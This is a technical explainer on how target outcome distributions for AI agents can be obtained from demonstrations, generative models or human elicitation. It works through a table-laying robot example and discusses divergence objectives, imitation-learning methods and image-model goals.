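# Where target outcome distributions come from: demonstrations, generative models and human elicitation

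## Goals stated as probability distributions over outcomes

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot arm or a game-playing program. Its designers have to give it a goal in a form it can compute with. They may specify a state for it to reach, or write a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation so that the agent can seek a high total. A less familiar option is to assign a probability to every possible outcome and have the agent act so that outcomes occur with those probabilities. These probabilities form the target distribution, written p*.

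Goals stated as probability distributions over outcomes appear in robotics, in reinforcement learning (where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error) and in active inference, a neuroscience theory that brains, and machines built on the same principle, act to reach the states they expect to be in. Researchers in all three fields have worked out in some detail how an agent can move its outcomes towards a target distribution. They have written far less about where the target should come from, even though an agent that matches a bad target perfectly will still behave badly. Designers could fit the probabilities to what people do, take them from a model trained to generate text, images or video, or ask people for them. Comparing these options requires knowing how the agent uses the probabilities.

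An outcome is whatever the probabilities describe, such as the final state of a room, the states an agent passes through on the way, an image, a video or a description in words. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Outcomes vary when the same policy is run many times, partly because the world is noisy and partly because the policy itself may involve chance. The distribution of those outcomes is the achieved distribution, q. The agent can change q only by changing its policy.

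### A robot that lays a table

Suppose a household robot lays the table every evening, with three possible outcomes: the table is tidy, the table is usable but a bit messy, or a cup is broken. The target distribution over these outcomes is p* = (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), in that order. Why anyone would assign 0.02 to a broken cup depends on where the numbers came from, but for now we take them as given.

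The usual measure of the gap between q and p* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(q||p*) = Σ q(x) log [ q(x) / p*(x) ]

For each outcome x, divide the probability that the robot produces it by its probability in the target, and take the logarithm (a natural logarithm here). Then average over outcomes, weighting each by how often the robot produces it. The total is zero when q and p* are identical and positive otherwise. It helps to split it in two:

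KL(q||p*) = [average of −log p*(x) under q] − [entropy of q]

The first bracket is the cross-entropy, which is low when the robot mostly produces outcomes that are probable under the target. Entropy measures how varied the robot's outcomes are, and it is zero for a robot that produces the same outcome every evening. Minimising the KL divergence therefore rewards variety, while minimising the cross-entropy alone does not.

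| What the robot does | Tidy | Usable | Broken cup | KL(q to p*) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tidy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Never breaks a cup, otherwise in proportion | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.618 |
| Exact match | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.684 |

The always-tidy robot scores 0.357 on both measures because its entropy is zero. Matching the target exactly lowers the KL divergence to 0 but raises the cross-entropy to 0.684, because some evenings then end in outcomes that the target makes less probable than a tidy table. A robot that minimises KL divergence therefore breaks a cup one evening in fifty, deliberately if necessary, whereas one that minimises cross-entropy never breaks a cup, provided it can lay a tidy table every time.

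*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) calls these the divergence objective and the evidence objective. Under the evidence objective, which uses cross-entropy, an agent only has to find the target's largest peak, whereas the divergence objective pushes it to produce a distribution of outcomes as broad and complicated as the target. The two objectives coincide when the target is very sharply peaked. If it puts 0.999 on a tidy table, both robots leave the table tidy practically every evening. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, uses the same distinction to explain why some agents explore. He has also argued that matching a target is safer than maximising when the agent is very capable.

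The distinction bears directly on how good a source of targets has to be. Change p* to (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) and the cross-entropy robot carries on exactly as before, while the matching robot now breaks a cup one evening in five. If the agent can pick its outcome with certainty, the cross-entropy objective only needs the source to get the most probable outcome right. Matching needs every probability right, including the small ones, which are the hardest to estimate. (This contrast softens when results are uncertain. A robot choosing between a fast method that sometimes breaks cups and a slow one that often leaves a mess will use the lower probabilities under either objective.)

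### The direction of the comparison

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The reverse KL, KL(q||p*), averages over the outcomes the agent produces. The forward KL, KL(p*||q), averages over the outcomes in the target, and its value can be very different. In the middle row of the table, the robot never breaks a cup. Its reverse KL is only 0.020, but its forward KL is infinite because the target gives some probability to breaking one.

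The reverse KL is infinite in the opposite case, when the robot might produce an outcome outside the target's support (the set of outcomes to which the target gives more than zero probability). If the target gives a broken cup a probability of exactly 0, any robot with even a slight chance of breaking one has an infinite reverse KL. A target probability of 0 therefore works as a prohibition, while 0.02 works as something like a quota, even though the two numbers are close.

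Conkey and Hermans (2020) ran into this in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*. Their simulated vehicle's predicted position was always a Gaussian, or bell curve, which gives some probability to every point on the plane, so they had to use the forward direction for goals confined to a bounded region. When the goal had two separate peaks, the planner using the reverse direction drove the vehicle to one of them, depending on where its search started. With the forward direction, it tried to cover both peaks with a single bell curve and stopped the vehicle between them, where the goal distribution had little probability. They think stopping in between is usually undesirable, though it might suit a surveillance robot that has to stay near several sites at once. From here on, matching means minimising the reverse KL unless the text says otherwise.

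### What matching looks like in a planner

Conkey and Hermans also built a test in which matching and cross-entropy give different results. Their planner starts from an estimate of the current state and a model of how actions change it, including noise. For each candidate plan, it passes a few representative points through the model one step at a time, fits a Gaussian to the resulting points, and uses that as q for the final state. It then computes the loss between q and the goal distribution, adds any penalties incurred along the way, and adjusts the plan to reduce the total.

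The task was to roll a ball towards a spot on a flat surface. The planner chose the ball's starting position and velocity but could not control it afterwards. The goal was a Gaussian around the spot. A patch near the route added noise to the ball's motion, as ice might. When the planner minimised the KL divergence, it sent the ball close to the patch and used the extra noise to spread out the finishing positions, which had a divergence of 0.796 from the goal. When it minimised cross-entropy, it avoided the patch, and the finishing positions clustered tightly around the centre, with a divergence of 2.272.

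Which plan is better depends on what the Gaussian was for. If it meant that the balls should land near the centre, and the nearer the better, then the planner that sought out the ice chose badly. If someone wanted the balls scattered, like seed over a bed, then only the matching plan worked. Conkey and Hermans define a goal distribution as the robot's belief about which states satisfy the goal. On that reading, a probability of 0.28 expresses doubt about what is wanted, and there is no obvious reason to produce that outcome 28% of the time. On the other reading, 0.28 is the share of results that someone wants. The formula is the same in both cases, so whoever supplies the target has to specify which they mean.

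A simpler way to match a goal distribution is to sample outcomes from it and pursue each one. Conkey and Hermans drew 50 points from the goal distribution, made a separate plan for each, and ran each plan ten times. The pooled results had a divergence of 0.770, slightly better than the single KL plan. The table-laying robot could do the same with a bag of fifty cards, 35 marked "tidy", 14 "usable" and one "broken cup". Each evening it draws a card, produces the outcome marked on it, and puts the card back. The agent needs samples from p* but never has to compute a probability, which is convenient if the target comes from a model that can only produce examples. It must still account for noise when it pursues each sample. A version of the planner that ignored the noise sent some balls straight over the patch and had a divergence of 1.388.

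### Rewards as targets

The card counts also show how rewards and target distributions connect. Give the robot a reward of 3.56 for a tidy table, 2.64 for a usable one and 0 for a broken cup. Raise e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of each reward, and the results are about 35, 14 and 1. Divide by their total, 50, and out comes (0.70, 0.28, 0.02). In general,

p*(x) = exp(r(x)) / Z

where r is the reward and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, and it turns any reward function into a target as long as Z is finite. The conversion runs backwards too: log p* is the reward, up to a constant that makes no difference to the choice of policy. Minimising the cross-entropy is then the same as maximising expected reward, and minimising the reverse KL is the same as maximising expected reward plus the entropy of the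 outcomes.

Translating rewards into a target distribution makes their scale matter. Doubling all three rewards doesn't change how a reward-maximising robot behaves, but it changes the target to roughly (0.861, 0.138, 0.001). A robot that matches this target breaks a cup about one evening in 1,400, instead of one in fifty. Engineers often pick the scale of a reward for convenience, but it affects how often a matching robot breaks cups.

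In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) place everything an agent senses, does and internally represents in one joint distribution and set a target over all of it. They treat perception and action as two ways of reducing the same reverse KL. Perception adjusts the agent's beliefs to fit its inputs, and action changes the inputs. Many known objectives then correspond to particular choices of target. To recover ordinary expected reward, they multiply the exponentiated reward by the agent's own achieved distribution, which cancels the entropy term. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It also notes that KL minimisation can trivially describe any agent whose behaviour has settled down, by taking whatever the agent already does as the target. So finding a target that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the target was a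 good one, or that anyone chose it.

Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, use the connection to avoid writing a reward by hand. A person specifies only the state that the agent should reach. Rudner and colleagues then train a policy to minimise the KL divergence from its own distribution over sequences of states and actions to the distribution conditional on reaching that state. In the resulting objective, the log-probability of reaching the specified state from the current one acts as a reward, alongside a penalty for deviating from a default policy. Their method learned faster than the alternatives they tried on a range of simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks.

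Deriving p* from a reward leaves open where the goal came from, because someone had to write the reward. For example, researchers who test active inference agents in standard reinforcement-learning environments commonly take the environment's built-in reward as what the agent prefers to observe. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) points out that a living organism can plausibly get its preferences from the need to stay alive, such as by maintaining its body temperature and level of hunger, but that defining the correct preferences for an artificial agent can be problematic.

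### Familiar goals as special cases

Target distributions include most of the goals that engineers already use. Conkey and Hermans go through the main ones:

| Ordinary goal | Target distribution | What the agent ends up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Reach this exact point | All probability on one point | Maximise the probability of arriving there (forward direction) |
| Get anywhere inside this region | Uniform over the region, zero outside | Accept any point inside, reject every point outside (no noise, reverse direction) |
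| Get close to this point | Gaussian around the point | Minimise expected squared distance, weighted by how tight the Gaussian is |

The last two rows use the cross-entropy objective. The Gaussian row probably covers the most existing practice, since many robot controllers minimise a squared distance. Tuning the weights in such a controller in effect sets the width of a target distribution. When the goal is a region and motion is noisy, Conkey and Hermans say that the forward objective amounts to maximising the probability of ending up inside the region. That isn't quite right, because their derivation replaces an integral of log-probabilities with an integral of probabilities, and the logarithmic version also penalises an agent for leaving parts of the region uncovered.

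They also list mixtures of several Gaussians, a distribution for orientations in space, and a classifier trained on examples of success. They use the classifier directly as a goal, after training it on sample points inside and outside the goal region. The article is about planning, and they state that they assume the goal distribution is given. They suggest that engineers can write it down when the form is simple or estimate it from data when it isn't, and they leave learning goal distributions to future work.

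### Four ways of writing the same goal

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, studied how much the form of the target matters. They say the literature has given "hardly any attention" to how to specify the preference distribution (their name for p*), or to how a given specification affects an agent. They used a deliberately small test, in which an agent starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and should reach the bottom right. The agent doesn't know in advance what its moves do. It compares 256 sequences of four moves, six of which lead to the goal, and scores them partly by the KL divergence from its predicted distribution over states to the target distribution, and partly by how much it expects to learn.

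The targets differed in two respects. A hard target puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft one spreads it over the grid according to distance from the goal. A target can also stay fixed throughout or change at every time step to trace a path from start to finish, an approach called goal shaping. Ten agents trained on each of the four combinations for 200 episodes.

| Target | Reaching the goal | Learning about the grid |
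|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a path | Every agent succeeds from episode 8 onwards | Settles on one route |
| Soft, with a path | Slower, with occasional failures even after episode 17 | Settles on one route |
| Hard, no path | Sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% of agents succeed in most episodes | Finds all six routes |
| Soft, no path | Much the same, marginally better overall | Finds all six routes |

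Agents whose target included a path made fewer mistakes than agents whose target didn't, but they learned less about where their moves led. Torresan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the agents without a path might cope better if one of the routes were blocked. Among those agents, the ones with soft targets spent 15% of the time at the goal, and the ones with hard targets spent 14.2%. With ten agents of each kind, that difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

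The study also found that, without a path, agents sometimes gave better scores to sequences that failed than to sequences that worked, because they had rarely tried the failing ones and didn't know where those led. This effect comes from the KL divergence itself. For example, a hard target might put 0.92 on the goal tile and 0.01 on each of the other eight. An agent certain that a plan ends on a wrong tile gets a KL divergence of 4.61. An agent that doesn't know where the plan ends, and spreads its prediction evenly over all nine tiles, gets only 1.91. (These figures are illustrative and not from the study.) The agent therefore prefers a plan with an unknown outcome to one it knows will fail, which encourages it to explore. Softening the target reduces the effect. In a toy grid the effect is harmless and even useful, but it means that the shape of a target influences how an agent explores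 as well as where it ends up.

The experiment provides limited evidence on where targets should come from. The researchers wrote all four targets by hand, already knowing the right answer, and the best-performing target contained the most of that answer, spelling out a correct route tile by tile. They acknowledge that specifying a desired trajectory may not be feasible in more complex environments, and they compare writing targets to designing a reward function. Nobody can write out a probability for every arrangement of plates, glasses and cutlery on a real table, let alone for every step of laying it.

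### Three places to get a target

One way to obtain the target distribution p* is to collect demonstrations, which are records of people or expert systems doing the task, and fit p* to their outcomes. For the table, that means counting how real tables turn out, including breakages. Another is to take a generative model, which has learned from a large body of text, images or video to produce similar material, and treat its outputs for "a laid table" as samples from p*. The remaining option is elicitation, in which people supply the target through their answers, choices or hand-picked examples. Someone would then have to say whether one broken cup in fifty is what they want.

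## The case for fitting the target to what people do

People can do many things they can't spell out. Most adults can lay a table, but few could say how far a fork should sit from the plate, or how crooked a knife can be before the table stops counting as tidy. Recordings of people laying tables contain that information and show how often each outcome occurs. If 200 recorded evenings end in 140 tidy tables, 56 usable ones and 4 broken cups, we can divide by 200 to get p* = (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) without asking anyone to put a value on a tidy table.

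Roboticists usually direct this argument at reward functions. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) lists driving, tying knots and cooperating with people as tasks where rewards remain hard to design, and argues that an expert can more easily show the behaviour than specify the reward. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) makes the stronger claim that for some tasks nobody can write a reward function that captures the details of what they want. The argument also applies to hand-written targets, because log p* is itself a reward.

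Recorded outcomes are also known to be possible, because each has happened at least once, whereas someone who makes up a distribution may include a table setting that nobody could lay. But a recording only shows what was possible for the body in it, and a robot with a two-fingered gripper may not manage what a pair of hands did. Recordings also include people's mistakes, such as the four broken cups, and a robot that matches the target will copy those too.

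### State marginals and copied actions

Counting finished tables is enough if only the end result matters. In driving or walking, everything along the way matters, so researchers count the states that an agent passes through. The state marginal of a policy π is

ρ_π(s) = E[ (1/T) Σ_t 1(s_t = s) ]

*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy's state marginal at s as the share of its T steps spent in state s, averaged over many runs. Those steps are counted with the term 1(s_t = s), which equals 1 if the agent is in s at step t and 0 otherwise. If a robot spends 30 of 100 steps at the cupboard on one evening and 50 of 100 on the next, its marginal there over the two evenings is 0.40. Other researchers use a version that gives early steps more weight. Fitting the target to demonstrations means setting p* to the expert's state marginal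 and training the agent until its own marginal, q, matches.

A more obvious way to use demonstrations is to copy the actions. In behavioural cloning, a model learns to predict what the expert did in each recorded state, and the agent then does whatever the model predicts. The agent doesn't need to practise, but the model has only learned about states the expert visited. Suppose a table-laying robot trained this way makes a wrong move on 1% of steps. Over 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one, and after that it may face a table unlike any in the recordings. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of learning without recorded actions, describes how such an agent drifts further from the expert over time. Enough demonstrations can fix this, but they are expensive to collect.

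The forward KL divergence shows what cloning misses. Write ρ_E(s,a) for how often the expert is in state s and takes action a. Then

KL(ρ_E(s,a) || ρ_π(s,a)) = KL(ρ_E(s) || ρ_π(s)) + [average of KL(π_E(a|s) || π(a|s)) over the expert's states]

Cloning directly reduces only the last term. A perfect clone would bring both to zero, but an imperfect one can choose nearly the right action in every state the expert visited and still spend its time in the wrong states. Matching state marginals reduces the other term, but it requires the agent to act in the world, or in a simulator, to find out which states its policy leads to.

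### Training a policy against a density model

Lee and colleagues didn't use demonstrations. They wanted agents that explore well, so their target was usually uniform over all states. But their algorithm is the plainest version of marginal matching. Minimising the reverse KL is the same as maximising the average of

r(s) = log p*(s) − log ρ_π(s)

which is positive in states that the agent visits too rarely and negative in states that it visits too often. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't maximise this directly, because the reward changes whenever the policy does. Lee and colleagues therefore train a second model, a density model, to estimate how often the agent visits each state. They fit it to the states visited so far, train the policy on log p* minus the log of the estimated density, add the newly visited states to the pool, and repeat. Formally this is a game in which the density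 model is rewarded for describing the agent's visits accurately, and the policy for going where the estimated density is too low. If the density model is flexible enough to describe any policy, the solution of the game is also the solution of the original matching problem.

The alternation can cycle. Suppose the target is to spend half the time in the kitchen and half in the dining room, but the robot starts out always in the kitchen. The density model might then estimate 0.99 for the kitchen and 0.01 for the dining room, giving rewards of −0.68 and 3.91. The robot moves to the dining room and stays there. Once the density model has been updated to match, the rewards swap and the robot goes back to the kitchen. Lee and colleagues observed this in a small gridworld, where the policy and the density model kept switching between the left and right halves.

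The remedy is to have each side respond to the average of everything the other has done so far, a procedure known as fictitious play. This produces a collection of policies that together match the target. The agent picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. In a test on a real three-fingered robot hand, the target was uniform over the angles of a handle, and the method turned the handle further in both directions than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did.

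The algorithm needs to compute p*(s) for any state. That is easy when someone has drawn the density by hand, but recordings of people provide only samples.

### Learning from samples with a classifier

Ghasemipour and colleagues get round this with f-MAX, which never computes either density. It trains a classifier, called a discriminator, on a mixture of states and actions from the expert and from the agent, and the classifier estimates the probability c that a given example came from the expert. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier outputs

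c = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

so that log c − log(1 − c) = log(ρ_E / ρ_π). If a situation makes up 6% of the expert's data and 2% of the agent's, c is 0.75 and the log-ratio is log 3, or 1.10. The agent trains on a reward computed from this ratio, the classifier retrains on the agent's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this adversarial imitation, after the generative adversarial networks that once dominated image generation and train in the same way.

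The "f" refers to a family of divergences that includes both directions of the KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that two existing methods, AIRL and GAIL, differ in which divergence they minimise, and added a third, FAIRL, for the forward KL. The same ratio leads to quite different rewards (the values below follow from their formulas):

| Expert's visits compared with agent's | Reverse KL (AIRL) | Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | Forward KL (FAIRL) |
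|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as many | 1.10 | −0.29 | −3.30 |
| Equal | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| A third as many | −1.10 | −1.39 | 0.37 |

The last column seems to be the wrong way round, since it penalizes the agent for going where the expert goes more often than the agent does. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as making the agent cover the expert's distribution gradually, starting in regions where the expert rarely goes and moving towards the common ones.

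They used the three methods to find out why adversarial imitation beats cloning. It might be because of the direction of the KL, because cloning uses the forward direction and AIRL the reverse. Or it might be because adversarial methods match states as well as actions. FAIRL separates the two explanations, as it uses the forward direction but still matches states. The experts were agents that had already learned four simulated walking and running tasks by reinforcement learning. Each imitator received 4, 16 or 32 trajectories (complete recorded runs), thinned to every twentieth step. The scores are average total rewards over three training runs, with the agent always taking its most probable action:

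| Method and number of trajectories | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL, 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL, 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Cloning, 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL, 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL, 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |

FAIRL beat cloning by about as much as AIRL did, so the direction of the KL can't be the main reason cloning did worse. DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in states the learner has reached, scored between 3,460 and 8,418 on the four tasks, not far above AIRL and FAIRL. This also suggests that cloning struggles because of the states it strays into. The size of the gap is less reliable. Cloning did worse on Walker with 32 trajectories than with 4, which suggests its scores are noisy, and keeping only one step in twenty probably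 hurts it because it learns from individual state-action pairs.

### A reward that survives training

Once the agent matches the expert, the best classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the log-ratio is zero and a new agent trained on it would learn nothing. Ni and colleagues designed f-IRL to learn a stationary reward, a fixed function of the state that would lead a new agent to the expert's state marginal.

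The method starts with an arbitrary reward function and trains a policy to score well on it while keeping its actions varied. It then compares the agent's states with the expert's, using a density model if p* is available as a formula and a classifier if there are only samples. Finally it adjusts the reward's parameters θ using the gradient

∇L = (1/αT) · cov( Σ_t h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_θ(s_t)), Σ_t ∇r_θ(s_t) )

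where L is the divergence between the two state marginals, α sets how varied the actions are, ρ_θ is the marginal of the current policy, and cov is the covariance across the agent's runs. The function h depends on the choice of divergence, but it always falls as the ratio rises. Moving against the gradient therefore raises the reward along runs that pass through states the expert visits more than the agent does. On harder tasks, an untrained agent's runs look so unlike the expert's that this signal is weak, so Ni and colleagues mix in the expert's own trajectories. The mixture biases the gradient until the agent has caught up.

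They tested the method on the same four kinds of simulated body. Cloning copied the expert's actions, while the rewards and classifiers in the other methods depended only on states. These are average returns as a share of the expert's, with 1 and 16 trajectories:

| Method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.00, 0.16 | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.47 |
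| f-MAX (reverse KL) | 0.94, 0.91 | 0.49, 0.47 | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.62 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse RL | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.54, 0.81 |
| f-IRL (forward KL) | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.82, 0.84 |

A single recorded run was enough to get within about 10% of the expert on three of the four tasks. But the older maximum-entropy method, which recovers a reward by fitting a distribution over whole runs, did almost as well except on Ant with one run. The f-MAX row isn't comparable with the previous table, because here f-MAX was given only states. Ni and colleagues also found f-MAX extremely sensitive to its settings. They rebuilt AIRL on the same learning algorithm as f-IRL, but couldn't get it above 0.19 of the expert's return on any task. They dispute Ghasemipour and colleagues' claim that AIRL minimises the reverse KL between state marginals.

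The stationary reward was still useful when the body changed. Ni and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then used it to train a new policy on an ant with two legs shrunk and disabled. The new policy scored 141, while a policy trained with GAIL on the intact ant and transferred directly scored −30. The maximum-entropy method did slightly better, at 146, and training on the task's true reward gave 316, more than twice either score.

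These experiments support a narrower claim than the case for demonstrations needs. The experts were computer programs trained on rewards that researchers had already written, so the experiments didn't test whether demonstrations capture knowledge that people can't put into words. The scores also measure skill, so an agent that repeated the expert's single best run every time would score at least as well as one that reproduced the expert's full variety, even though it would match the expert's distribution much less closely. Ni and colleagues did measure the divergence directly on a simulated two-jointed arm, and f-IRL came closer to the target than the other methods, but they had written that target as a formula. A few demonstrations also give little information about rare outcomes. If people break a cup on 2% of evenings, four recorded evenings have a 92% chance of containing no breakage,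 and the fitted target would then give breakages zero probability.

### Diffusion models in place of the classifier

The results from 2019 and 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have moved on to bodies that are harder to control, such as simulated humanoids, and have looked for something more stable than a classifier that has to be repeatedly retrained. *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion models, which had already largely replaced adversarial models in image generation.

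A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to an example. This teaches it the score of the data, the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. Wu and colleagues' method, SMILING, trains one such network on the expert's states and then keeps it fixed. It trains a second network on states from all the agent's policies so far, much as in fictitious play. To calculate the penalty for a state, SMILING adds noise to it, has both networks predict the noise, and subtracts the agent network's squared error from the expert network's. If the agent often visits a state that the expert never does, the expert network's error is large and the agent network's is small, so the penalty is high. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to keep the total penalty low, and the process repeats.

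Wu and colleagues present this method as a way to avoid adversarial training, although they derive it from a two-player game. Both networks learn by ordinary regression (predicting a known number), which is easier and more stable than training a discriminator. They also prove that the method can need fewer demonstrations. In earlier bounds, the gap between the agent's performance and the expert's shrinks with the square root of the number of expert states, so four times the data halves it. Under their bound, four times the data can cut the gap to a quarter if either the expert or the agent performs consistently from run to run and errors from limited computation are negligible.

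Their experiments again used trained programs as experts. Each task had five expert episodes of 1,000 steps, which recorded states but not actions. SMILING outperformed every alternative on five of six tasks, including walking, crawling and moving between poles with a humanoid body. On the sixth, sitting down, no method reached the expert's level, though SMILING learned fastest. The adversarial baseline collapsed on crawling, and on humanoid walking it needed 25,000 expert states to get about as close to the expert as SMILING did with 5,000.

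SMILING also produces something that the classifier methods don't, a standing model of the target itself. Engineers could in principle draw samples from the expert's network and check whether those are outcomes they want before training any agent. (Video models trained on expert recordings extend the same idea from lists of joint positions to moving pictures.)

Some later work still uses a classifier. *FM-IRL* (2025) fits a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion, to the expert's states and actions together, and builds it into the discriminator that supplies the reward. The aim is to keep the detail that the generative model captures about the expert while training a simpler policy by trial and error, because training a flow-matching policy that way is unstable and takes a lot of computation. Burnwal and colleagues describe another family, DICE, which first works out the distribution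 that the agent should have and then derives a policy from it. Some of these methods can learn from recordings of the agent's own earlier actions instead of new practice.

### Learning what an active inference agent prefers

In active inference, the target distribution is called the prior preference and is defined over observations instead of states. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, say it is unclear how to set this distribution. Researchers had often used the final goal as the preference at every time step, which doesn't specify what the agent should prefer to observe on the way there. Torresan and colleagues specified these intermediate preferences by hand for their gridworld, but expert demonstrations could supply them automatically.

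An active inference agent picks actions that minimise its expected free energy. Shin and colleagues show that this quantity follows nearly the same recursive equation as the value function in reinforcement learning, with the sign reversed, so that standard algorithms can work with it. The reward for each step is

R = log p*(o) + log [ q(s|o) / p(s | previous state, action) ]

Here o is the next observation, s is the hidden state behind it, p is the agent's prediction of that state before the observation, and q (in this formula only) is its belief afterward. The first term is high when the observation is probable under the preference p*. The second rewards the agent for learning about the hidden state. Shin and colleagues fit p* to expert demonstrations and report performance comparable to traditional inverse reinforcement learning.

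If the agent can predict exactly what each action will do and can observe the state clearly, observing gives it no new information and the formula's second term vanishes. Only log p*(o) is left, which is the cross-entropy objective, so the agent seeks the outcome the expert saw most often instead of matching the expert's full distribution of outcomes.

### What a state marginal leaves out

Even a perfect match can go badly wrong, because two different policies can have the same state marginal. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of an expert that moves clockwise round a circle and an imitator that moves anticlockwise but visits every point exactly as often. Ghasemipour and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, and say that matching state marginals therefore isn't really imitation.

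A recording of someone laying a table, played in reverse, shows someone clearing it. Both versions pass through the same arrangements for the same lengths of time, so their state marginals are identical. A household robot trained only on how often each arrangement occurs could learn either task.

State marginals also don't distinguish variety within a run from variety between runs. A robot that spends half of every evening in the kitchen has the same marginal as one that spends every other evening entirely in the kitchen. Fictitious play can produce the second robot because it picks one policy per episode.

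Adding the time step to the state distinguishes laying a table from clearing it, because only the person laying it has a bare table at the first step. It doesn't distinguish the two directions around the circle if the starting point is random, because every position is then equally likely at every step in either direction.

Recording actions solves the problem more thoroughly. If ρ(s,a) is the share of time that an agent spends in state s taking action a, then in every state it visits the policy has to be

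π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_a ρ(s,a)

When the target covers states and actions together, only one policy fits it. If the expert always steps clockwise from position three, the imitator must do the same. This is why f-MAX used states and actions together when it imitated experts. But recordings of people rarely include actions in a form that a robot can use. A video shows where a hand went, but not what torque each joint of a robot arm should apply.

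### Matching transitions or whole runs

The usual reply is to match transitions, meaning pairs of consecutive states. Moving a plate from the cupboard to the table is a different transition from moving it back, so laying the table can be distinguished from clearing it without recording actions. The clockwise and anticlockwise agents can be distinguished in the same way.

Matching transitions assumes that the imitator can make the same moves as the expert. A robot with half the expert's top speed may never make any of them, even if it passes through all the same places. Burnwal and colleagues point out that two robots of the same model can differ in this way because of a low battery, a mechanical fault, a heavier load or a slippery floor. Some methods try to identify which of the expert's transitions the imitator can make and match only those. Others match state marginals instead and accept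 the ambiguity. When the expert is a person, researchers also have to translate, either by learning a mapping from the person's states to the robot's or by finding features that describe both. The target is then a distribution over translated states, so it includes any errors made in the translation.

Matching pairs of consecutive observations can still miss longer patterns. Suppose someone sets six places at a table, all blue on half the evenings and all white on the other half, and the robot's camera sees one place at a time, with bare wood between them. Every transition is between bare wood and blue or between bare wood and white. A robot that picks a colour at random for each place matches the rates of all these transitions, but only one in 32 of its tables will be all one colour.

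A distribution over whole runs would record that the colours go together. The maximum-entropy method in Ni and colleagues' comparison matches a distribution of this kind. It makes the probability of a run proportional to its probability under the environment's dynamics multiplied by exp(r/α), where r is the run's total reward. In their version, the total is a sum of rewards for single states. If a state is one camera view, no such sum can express a preference for tables that are all one colour, because blue earns the same reward whatever came before. The state would also have to include the colours the robot has already used.

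Whole runs are also scarce. The five episodes that Wu and colleagues used for each task provided 5,000 states and 4,995 transitions, but only five runs.

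## The case for sampling the target from image and language models

The internet holds millions of pictures of laid tables, which show where people put forks. A generative model trained on enough captioned pictures can draw a new laid table on request, so it can supply a target for a task that nobody has demonstrated to a robot.

In *DALL-E-Bot*, Kapelyukh, Vosylius and Johns (2023) argue for taking the target from an image model when a robot arranges objects. Earlier robots learned from example layouts, often hundreds or thousands of them, which tied each robot to particular objects and rooms. But web images of scenes that people have arranged already reflect people's preferences, and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (Gao, Hu and colleagues,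 2023) adds that a picture is usually more detailed and less ambiguous than a sentence. So someone can type one line and get back a goal that specifies the position of every fork, along with details they never thought about.

### A prompt as a condition on a distribution

Write ℓ for the prompt and s for what the model is given of the current scene. An image generator with learned parameters θ defines a distribution over pictures x given these two, and we can use that as the target:

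p*(x) = p_θ(x | ℓ, s)

Each picture the model generates is one sample from p*. Bayes' rule shows what the prompt contributes:

p_θ(x | ℓ, s) ∝ p_θ(x | s) · p_θ(ℓ | x, s)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The right side multiplies the probability of the picture without the prompt by the probability that someone would caption that picture with those words. Adding a word to a prompt therefore reweights the pictures. Suppose the prompt "a laid table" gives probabilities of (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) for a tidy, usable and broken cup, and that people add the word "neat" to half of the tidy pictures, one in twenty of the usable ones and none of the broken ones. Then "a neat laid table" gives about (0.96, 0.04, 0). Kapelyukh and colleagues saw something like this when they added "neat, precise, ordered, geometric" to a prompt for a dining table and got neater-looking images.

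Real generators follow the formula only roughly. Most use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the prompt. This makes pictures fit the words better but reduces their variety.

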